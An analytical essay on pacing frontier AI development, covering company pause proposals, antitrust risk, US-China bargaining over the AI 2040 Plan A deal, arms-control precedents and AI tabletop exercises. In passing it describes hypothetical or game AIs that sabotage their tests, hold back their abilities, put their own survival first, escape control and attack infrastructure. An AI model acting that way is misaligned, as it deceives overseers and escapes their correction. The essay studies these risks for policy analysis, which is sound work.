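Many people at these companies say they would accept a slower pace if their rivals slowed too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask their employers to stop. The signatories included Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so senior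 leaders in at least two companies shared the concern. In September, Pachocki said labs might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

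1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't cause one. Amodei left the second step to the industry as a whole and said parts of it would need government support.

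Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Others objected to who was proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed to slow the race. A leader gains from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, which gives its rivals a reason to be suspicious but doesn't make the race less dangerous.

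The Trump administration was a bigger obstacle. Later that month, Condon reports, the President said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu takes the accord's message to be that companies should press ahead and police themselves.

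In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The outline was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also favours pacing through joint action by companies and government intervention, but leaves concrete proposals for later.

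Antitrust law makes joint action risky even when the companies want it. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They argue that the chief executives' public replies of 12 September amounted to an agreement that would make subscriptions worth less than they would be under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

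The suit may well fail, because rivals who praise the same essay have not clearly agreed to do anything. A signed limit on training would be much easier to attack, and good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that judges could not excuse a restraint because competition itself was dangerous. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them.

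### Pauses in scenarios

OpenAI paused voluntarily twice in three months, so a scenario in which AI companies never do so is already out of date. But both pauses lasted weeks, the first covered only part of the company's training, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, so they don't support a scenario in which a company stops for a year. A writer who includes a voluntary pause should specify what stops, what continues, what would end the pause, and who outside the company can check.

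A long pause needs a further cause, such as a rival that has also stopped, a government order, or a staff revolt. A joint pause needs the most explanation. Four chief executives supported slowing down within a day, but almost three months later they had announced no shared limit on training. If companies in a scenario agree to such a limit, the scenario should include the government action that makes it legal and a way for each company to check that the others are complying.

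### The company's side of the halt example

The chief executive can stop the training run, and only the board, which backs him, can overrule him. The head of safety can only make recommendations. A two-week stop would shorten the company's three-month lead over its American rival by about a sixth, and a ten-week investigation would shorten it by more than three quarters. Suppose the company also needs to raise money within six months and supplies the Defense Department. Its investors will tolerate a short delay, and its officials in Washington will warn against a public fight. The risk of liability is a reason to stop, because the altered logs would look terrible in court if the company carried on and the model later caused harm.

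The company will probably choose something close to what it already does. It would pause the main training run for two or three weeks, retrain the model, add monitoring, and let most copies keep writing code. That would meet the board's deadline and give the head of safety part of what she asked for.

A complete stop is possible if the researchers who build the model side with her. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that most of them threaten to leave, and that the company stops half the time if they do and 5 per cent of the time if they don't. The overall chance of a voluntary stop is then 14 per cent (0.2 × 0.5 plus 0.8 × 0.05), and about 70 per cent of that comes from cases where the researchers threaten to leave. A writer who wants the company to stop voluntarily should therefore include the threat in the scenario, along with what the researchers have seen and who has offered to hire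 them.

The company also has a good reason to act before the President does, because its chief executive would much rather have a pause he can end himself than an order he can't. If the company announces a short pause on the day the newspaper publishes, officials can accept that and avoid testing a doubtful legal power in court. The President's advisers would then discuss the terms of the pause, above all whether the company alone decides when it ends.

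## How states bargain, and whether agreements hold

In the halt example, one of the President's advisers might propose a joint pause with China. The President would then need terms that Beijing accepts and that Congress, the agencies and the AI companies won't wreck afterwards. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of problem a two-level game in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*.

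### Two negotiations at once

Negotiators for two governments look for terms they can both accept, but each also needs enough support at home, either in a formal vote or from the officials who have to carry out the deal. Putnam called the range of agreements that would get this support a country's win-set. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

In the halt example, the United States leads China by about six months. Suppose the two governments are bargaining over how large that lead will be when work resumes, which they can adjust by having American companies stop for longer than Chinese ones. The President would accept a lead of two months or more, and China's leader would accept five months or less, so the two of them could agree on anything from two to five months. But the President needs money from Congress for inspections, and the senators who control it insist on a lead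 of at least four months. The Chinese security officials who would have to admit American inspectors will accept three months at most, so no lead satisfies everyone.

The United States could offer something else, such as looser controls on chip exports. If that persuaded the Chinese officials to tolerate a lead of four and a half months, a deal would become possible. But because better chips would help China catch up, the senators might then insist on five months, which would make a deal impossible again.

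A forecaster won't know these limits exactly. If the American minimum is equally likely to be two, four or six months, and the Chinese maximum is equally likely to be one, three or five, the win-sets overlap in three of the nine combinations. If a frightening incident lowers each American figure by two months, they overlap in six. If it also raises each Chinese figure by two months, they overlap in eight. An incident that alarms both countries can therefore make a deal likely even if neither trusts the other more.

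Putnam noticed that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject further concessions. He also distinguished a government that cheats deliberately from one that can't deliver what it promised. Inspections can catch cheating, but they can't ensure that a signed treaty is ratified. President Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, for example, but the Senate never voted on it.

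### The deal in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* tells the most detailed story of a US-China deal on AI. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner carries out their campaign policy. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story deliberately leaves open who wins. In 2029 the new president agrees with China to avoid a race to superintelligence.

Kokotajlo set out the terms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Under these terms, both countries forbid companies from running automated research at full speed. Companies publish how they train their models and what research they are doing, but keep customers' conversations private. This openness lets companies in other countries catch up. Each government regulates its own industry and can see what the other allows.

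The two governments also have to know where the computing power is. Auditors watch the chip factories and the large data centres, and investigators trace older chips through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the project's estimate that these checks could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project calculates that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to become decisive.

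The deal's most unusual term is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily seize or destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada. The new chips also stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. If one side starts racing, the other can destroy the computing power that side has built since the deal, but it would lose its own new computing power too.

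The people who wrote Plan A don't expect it to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, and that their analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. 80,000 Hours' summary gives 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it". Friedman's figures imply a chance of about 1.6 to 8 per cent that the two countries adopt the deal and it lasts ten years without serious impairment. If the risk is constant, 48 per cent over ten years is about 6 per cent a year.

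### Would both governments sign?

Astral Codex Ten explains that in the story, America makes good decisions by assumption, but its rivals have to behave believably. China's consent is therefore a prediction, and Kokotajlo has to argue for it.

He told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders might come to fear losing control of AI, or realise that America's advantage in computing power will keep them behind. For now, he thinks they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side, and they probably won't want a deal while they hold both views. He thinks the United States is more likely to hold out, because a country in the lead is more inclined to think things are going fine.

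Friedman argues that Plan A treats a shared interest as if it were a bargain. The deal attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi discusses a similar worry, that China might accept equality but never permanent second place. If that is right, he thinks there are probably no terms both sides would accept, though he adds that many deals have looked impossible until a crisis produced them.

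Kokotajlo answers that the terms can change. In the story, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in computing power, and negotiators could adjust either. This shows that the two sides have something to trade, but not that any trade would satisfy both. He could meet much of Friedman's objection by stating the worst terms each government would accept and who at home would have to approve them.

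Friedman also objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. This would be a decisive criticism of a forecast, but the AI Futures Project presents only the effects of the deal as predictions, and a recommendation can reasonably assume that its reader follows it. The objection still holds where the scenario assumes decisions that the reader doesn't control. A president can make China an offer, but can't order the Senate to approve a treaty, the courts to allow the seizure of private data centres, or Canada to host a rival's computers.

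A president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president could cancel it just as easily. President Obama did this with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, even though inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Plan A would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

Kokotajlo cites the Trump administration's sudden use of export controls against Anthropic as evidence that governments can reverse themselves quickly. But officials needed only a letter to one company to do that, and an agreement that binds two rival states for a decade needs the consent of far more people.

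Kokotajlo regrets leaving serious domestic regulation out of the story. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, made a related criticism that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than the race with China does. Kokotajlo now thinks regulating at home first would also be a better strategy. He suggested requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and 20 per cent for research, which he guessed might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He thinks China would gain only a little, because so much of its progress comes from copying America's.

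Putnam's theory supports that order. China's negotiators can't easily tell whether an American president's promise would survive Congress, but a law already in force would remove much of that doubt.

Official talks have not got far. At the first US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The two leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Chatham House expects that durable rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating.

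Export controls may have made a deal harder. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling leaves even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are. If Beijing wanted a deal, it might be unable to prove that it had declared all of them.

### Disputes short of destruction

Plan A doesn't specify how the two governments would decide that a piece of research is too dangerous. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of a Chinese company that finds a method that lets AI keep learning on the job but breaks existing safety techniques. China's regulator sees no problem, but the United States does. American officials complain and perhaps threaten tariffs. If they are frightened enough, they destroy China's new data centres.

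One online critic objected that governments sign agreements largely to replace such threats with rules, and that few would give a rival power over their economies without knowing how they would settle disputes. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose. He said that he would gladly adopt a better design, and that even this loose arrangement is better than none.

Arms-control treaties usually include a way to deal with suspected violations. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences set up a standing commission where American and Soviet officials could raise them in private. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that appeared to break the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and then took the radar down. The commission couldn't force either side to comply, but the dispute never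 came close to war.

A commission would be easy to add to Plan A, so its absence is a poor reason to reject the recommendation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a rival to *AI 2040*, goes further and includes the full text of an example treaty and a plan for bringing it into force in stages. The gap is more serious for a forecast, because the two governments might never sign without a procedure for settling disputes. Speed is also a problem, since a dispute over an AI training run might have to end within days, and the dispute over the radar lasted six years.

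The danger would also be much harder to recognise. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, and both sides know it. Experts would disagree about whether a training run is about to get out of control. Kokotajlo accepts this, and his greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous because they wrongly think it is safe. He relies on published research to help prevent this, since a rival company could study the work and argue that it is unsafe.

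That should help when governments disagree honestly, but it helps less when a government wants an excuse, for example during a war over Taiwan. Friedman adds that if a rival can destroy data centres at any moment, a government might be tempted to strike first during a false alarm.

### Would anyone press the button?

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether the threat of destruction would work. Under the deal, research on better algorithms slows down but computing power keeps growing, by about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an uncontrolled burst of AI research goes about five times as fast with ten times as much computing power. A burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast), and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

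The two governments would therefore have to notice a violation and respond to it within days or hours. Forethought doubts they would choose to respond even if they could. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks, because the other would retaliate. By the same reasoning, neither side would destroy the other's data centres in response to a violation, because it would lose its own, so the violation would go unpunished.

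Suppose the United States breaks the deal, and Chinese leaders think an American victory would be five times as bad as losing their own new data centres. If a strike would certainly prevent that victory, they should order one only when they think the probability of an American victory is above 20 per cent. If a strike had only a 50 per cent chance of working, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. American officials would have a strong reason to keep the apparent risk below that threshold.

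China would have another reason to hesitate. By 2040 in the story, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent. Each country keeps its older chips in storage, beyond the rival's reach, and the United States has 80 per cent of those while China has 8 per cent. If everyone destroyed the new data centres, the United States' advantage over China would grow from less than twofold to tenfold. Forethought also points out that a rapidly automating economy could soon rebuild, so the plan puts chip factories and robots within the rival's reach too, which means a leader would have to destroy most of the physical economy.

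Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the cost is deliberate, because countries would use a cheap strike as a weapon in every trade dispute. He also accepts that the threat could fail. He imagines that a new American president favours AI, and that companies start racing after making real but incomplete progress on safety. The other countries are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies. He thinks this would still be much better than today's path, since the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

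Forethought prefers to do the reverse at first, banning new data centres while algorithms improve slowly. If that deal broke down, the racers would have to build the extra computing power before they could use it. Governments could also switch to Plan A's approach later, whereas nobody would want to scrap data centres they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but still prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because spare computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient kinds of AI.

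A policy can be worth recommending even if it is unlikely to succeed, but not if it would be worse than doing nothing. Suppose a deal that lasts lowers the risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent, and one that collapses with the computing power intact raises it to 60 per cent. With a 48 per cent chance of collapse, the overall risk is about 31 per cent (0.52 × 0.05 plus 0.48 × 0.6). That is a large improvement for Kokotajlo, who thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on humanity under current conditions. For someone who puts the current risk at 10 per cent, the deal would roughly triple it. Kokotajlo expects that a collapse would leave the world no worse off than before the deal, provided the two sides destroy the new computing power. His disagreement with Forethought is therefore mostly about what frightened leaders would do.

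### How scenarios portray China

In *AI 2027*, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. He had distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party convince him that China can no longer ignore the race. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, the top Chinese company in the story.

Critics object that he has no clear motive for taking over a company, and that the story leaves out why Chinese companies publish their models. He does have a motive in the text, because China is short of chips and a merger would pool them. But a government can tell companies to share chips without nationalising them.

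The point about publication is harder to answer. A company with few chips can't serve many foreign customers itself, but it can let them download a model and run it on their own machines. Publishing also attracts engineers and reaches buyers who wouldn't send their data to China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a disruptive technology secret gives only a temporary advantage. A merged, secretive national project would lose these benefits, so a scenario that includes one should explain why the Party thinks the loss is worthwhile. Companies that already publish would also give up less under Plan A's research transparency than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

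Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't trust anyone's predictions about which AI issues will matter politically in either country, so his general method is to work out what would be in the actors' interests and depict them pursuing it. This is sensible when an interest is obvious, but an outsider may misjudge how the Party sees its own interests. Friedman suggests that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

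Specialists disagree about what those leaders want from AI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes a strategy that treats frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as inseparable, and it finds AGI targets in national plans from August 2025. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that the idea of a race is misleading and that long-term development is the priority. Beijing could want both frontier breakthroughs and widespread use of AI, and still have to choose between them when chips are scarce. If The Wire China is right, fear of an American superintelligence is unlikely to lead China to negotiate soon, so a scenario should have a branch for each view.

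Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, objected to Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028. His research gives reasons to doubt any scenario in which being first settles the contest quickly. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a broadly useful technology by spreading it through the economy, which takes decades. Germany led the chemical industry before 1914, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it trained many ordinary engineers and spread new machine tools widely. Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at getting it adopted. AI that does its own research might break this pattern, but a scenario set in 2028 has to show how a few months' lead in a laboratory becomes national power.

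Research on Chinese policymaking also undermines the picture of one man giving orders. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of energy policy, *Policy Making in China* (1988), found authority so divided between ministries and provinces that projects needed long bargaining. Some of that remains true. Laying off miners is politically hard even without elections, and a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the latest Five-Year Plan finds the government surprisingly cautious about replacing coal, although the country added about 950 gigawatts of solar power in five years.

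Xi Jinping has since concentrated much more power at the top, including through a new Party commission on science and technology in 2023. The state can act fast against a company. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to start. But when the internet regulator proposed strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, companies and scholars objected, and the version that seven agencies issued in July was considerably softer. The draft required companies to ensure that training data was accurate, while the final rules called for effective measures to improve its accuracy.

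A forecaster can reasonably start by assuming that the top leadership can stop almost anything within days but needs ministries, provinces and companies to cooperate to build something new. In the halt example, China could probably order its companies to pause as quickly as the United States could. Letting American inspectors into its data centres would take longer, because the military and the security services would both want a say.

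### How long agreements take and how long they last

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed eight main agreements limiting their nuclear forces or missile defences.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1969 | 1972 | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1969 | 1972 | 1972–1977 | Expired |
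| SALT II | 1972 | 1979 | Never | The Senate never voted on it |
| INF Treaty | 1981 | 1987 | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1982 | 1991 | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| START II | 1992 | 1993 | Never | Russia gave it up when the ABM Treaty ended |
| Moscow Treaty | 2001 | 2002 | 2003–2011 | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it then expired |

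Six of the eight agreements came into force, and four of those lasted at least ten years. A stricter standard would reduce the four to three by excluding New START, whose inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The AI Futures Project's 48 per cent chance of collapse or impairment looks reasonable by comparison, and perhaps a little low. However, eight cases are very few, and all involve the same two countries.

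The table also leaves out every negotiation that never produced a signed agreement, so we can't use it to estimate how likely states are to reach one. China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons, and in July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan.

Four of the agreements took more than five years to negotiate or never came into force, and START I took nine years. New START took about one year, because its negotiators could copy definitions and inspection methods from START I. Plan A has no earlier agreement to copy from. Friedman notes that the project itself assessed core verification work as not started or behind schedule, yet the story goes from early prototypes to nearly complete monitoring in about three years. Kokotajlo replies that the countries could begin without new technology, by switching the chips off and sending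 people to check that they are cold. He estimates that a crash programme would then need six to 18 months to build monitored data centres. A government could do this, but it would lose most of the income from AI in the meantime.

Verification affects whether states comply. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The INF Treaty and START I allowed on-site inspections, and under them the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, destroyed thousands of missiles.

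Talks among many countries are usually slower. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, at the UN in Geneva for 13 years and still have no treaty. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules but left open whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The forum works by consensus, so a single government can hold up all the others. Campaigners against landmines bypassed the same forum in the 1990s, when Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately. Those governments had a treaty in 14 months, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. An AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers.

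The best precedents for a quick pause in the halt example are steps that governments took without a treaty. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, and the pause lasted almost three years until the Soviet Union resumed. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and invited Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and neither leader needed a vote or asked for inspections.

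The President could copy this by halting the American model and publicly inviting China to pause comparable work for 60 days. China could plausibly reply within two weeks. It would give up little by agreeing, because its developers are six months behind and would narrow the gap if they cheated while the American model was halted. The senators would soon demand inspections to guard against such cheating, and the two governments would have only the rest of the 60 days to negotiate them.

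## Role-play and tabletop exercises with human players

Whether the President would order a halt, or Beijing would accept a 60-day pause, depends on how people with different aims react to one another. A tabletop exercise explores this by giving those aims to players and letting them argue for a few hours. Each side has a player trying to get the best result for it, whereas a writer working alone has to imagine every side and may make the opposition too cooperative.

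### How an exercise reaches a decision

The organisers first choose the roles, and their choice affects the result. For the halt example, they might include the President, the national security adviser, three cabinet secretaries, the company's chief executive and head of safety, an American rival and China. If nobody plays the head of safety, the company's own plan will probably face less resistance.

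Each player then reads a brief on the role's goals, powers and private information. A good brief supplies facts and pressures, such as the Defense Department staff's daily use of the model, and leaves the player to work out a position. If the brief tells the Defense Secretary to oppose a halt, the organisers have decided that player's vote in advance. A player given only a job title will probably fall back on a stereotype, although top officials often don't hold the views their jobs suggest.

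Next, the facilitator describes the opening situation. Real officials would get the company's report in pieces, with some logs missing and the intelligence agencies unsure about China. Announcing that the model has definitely sabotaged its tests saves half an hour, but it keeps the players from arguing about whether the sabotage happened, and that argument might have decided the real meeting.

The players now make their moves, usually in rounds that stand for days or months. They talk, bargain privately and announce what they will do. Most of an exercise's realism comes from this stage, because players misread each other, form alliances and run out of time. But they can also do in one sentence what an agency would need 60 days to carry out.

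Adjudication follows each round and determines the results of the moves, either by a facilitator's judgement or by a rule. Suppose the President orders the halt and the company sues. If the facilitator says that a judge suspends the order, the rest of the game depends on the facilitator's opinion of how judges would rule. Rolling dice against a stated probability of suspension, such as 40 per cent, at least makes the assumption visible.

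Adjudicators can also overrule a result they dislike. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The controllers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do. They did this because thousands of real troops still had training to complete, but the final result was weak evidence of how such a war would go.

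The exercise ends with a debrief, where players explain their choices and say what would have changed their minds. A scenario writer may learn more from the debrief than from the outcome. For example, it may reveal that the player acting as President ordered a halt because the game had 20 minutes left rather than because the evidence was convincing, in which case the decision doesn't help the writer predict what a real President would do.

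### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises before publishing *AI 2027* and has run more since. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing in one of the later games. A dozen people sat around a conference table, including some playing the President and the White House chief of staff, and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. A facilitator from the project guided the game, and AI improved at the pace *AI 2027* had forecast.

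Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. With dice, the organisers can't decide in advance whether the AI is dangerous, although they still choose the odds.

The fixed pace is a bigger limitation. Players can explore what governments might do if *AI 2027* is right about the technology, but not what Congress would do with five more years. These later games start from the scenario's forecast, so a game that ends up resembling the scenario is not independent support for it.

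Two variants show how much a single brief can affect the outcome. In one, the American executive was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the project expects. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had those qualities and the United States did not, and the AIs won easily. A player in both games thought China had too little to offer a country that was ahead in computing power. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have pressed for a deal earlier and more aggressively. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

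With one game of each variant, we can't separate these explanations. A bolder player in China's seat might have reversed the result. But the comparison still raises a useful question for scenario writers about what a worried China could offer or threaten to make Washington stop.

The exercises have also produced moves that a writer might not have thought of. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, an aligned AI openly said it was holding back its abilities. The Western players were horrified and took this as proof that it had turned against them, although it was actually trying to arrange a smooth transition. The second game is relevant to the halt example because officials there also have to infer a model's motives from its poor performance.

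### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of a survey of ways to study the future of AI. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) finds that no available tool can reliably predict that future. Novelists have to entertain, single-discipline experts tend to forecast badly, and expert surveys show what people believe but not why. Avin considers workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, if they are realistic, draw on several disciplines and use data. He and his colleagues began with a free-form exercise in 2018 and gave it firmer rules the next year.

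The game lasts four to five hours and usually has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The teams compete to develop what the designers call radically transformative AI while dealing with each other and with unexpected events.

Three lead facilitators drew lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play over about four years. They found that races between teams were destabilising and that good outcomes depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams often reached agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity was very important because a team could lose its advantage to theft. A sudden crisis could also change the direction of a game. Axios reports that teams which think they are falling behind sometimes take military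 action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The developers say this concern has been growing.

These lessons come from the people who designed and ran the game. They also set it up as a race, so the players' decision to race is weak evidence of how real institutions would behave. The attacks by losing teams are better evidence, because nothing in such a game forces a team to attack. We can't use them to estimate how likely China is to bomb a data centre, but they suggest that people in second place consider attacking, an option missing from scenarios in which the second-placed power waits quietly for defeat.

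### RAND's Infinite Potential series

RAND, an American research organisation that has run policy games since the Cold War, uses a much shorter format. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which 10 to 16 players act as the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. They discuss options prepared by their fictional staffs and recommend a course to the President. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss their options and make a recommendation again. The exercise takes two hours, and players need no preparation.

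In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work with Beijing at once to lock down networks.

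They could not do all of these, so they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. All four groups wanted to strike back but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The groups that discussed the public's role disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

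*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario closer to the halt example. Players first heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company said it had already reached AGI and wanted government help. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

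Players in these games split partly because they held different beliefs, so some might have changed sides if they had learned that a first-mover advantage would last only three months.

Two later reports cover subjects other than the race with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, but they disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

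*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, November 2026) brings together 26 games on economic crisis and on business and civil society, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very fast. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

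That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scenarios present players with severe economic disruption, and a player who predicts disruption is partly repeating the brief. The players' search for a response is more informative. If officials from different agencies all try to use a programme and discover that none exists, they have revealed a fact about the government that a reader can check.

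RAND doesn't offer these games as forecasts. Girven, who works on the series, described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and in an early summary counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games* reports that the centre responsible has since run hundreds of simulations.

### Does role-play predict real decisions?

The best evidence that role-play can forecast decisions comes from experiments unrelated to AI. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, took six real conflicts with known outcomes, including a sit-in by Dutch artists at a museum, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between neighbouring states over river water. He disguised the conflicts that participants might recognise. Some participants read a description and picked the most likely decision from a short list. Others played the people involved and negotiated, and Green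 counted their decision as a forecast. He also asked 21 game theorists to predict the outcomes.

Green published the results in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). He and J. Scott Armstrong, a pioneer of forecasting research, later tested experts on eight conflicts, then extended the work to nine.

| Method | Conflicts | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement, mostly students | 6 | 207 | 28% |
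| Game theorists | 6 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play, mostly students | 6 | 158 | 64% |
| Unaided judgement, experts | 8 | 106 | 32% |
| Thinking oneself into the roles, students | 9 | 107 | 33% |
| Thinking oneself into the roles, experts | 9 | 101 | 31% |

Role-players were right about 60 per cent of the time on the nine conflicts, compared with about 28 per cent expected from random guessing.

The last two rows come from *Role thinking* (2011), in which Green and Armstrong asked people to consider how each party would see the situation, without acting it out. This is close to what a scenario writer does at a desk, and it helped very little. They argue that one person can't think through several rounds of action and reaction, whereas a group of role-players generates them by playing their parts. The game theorists may have had the same difficulty, since they too worked from a description.

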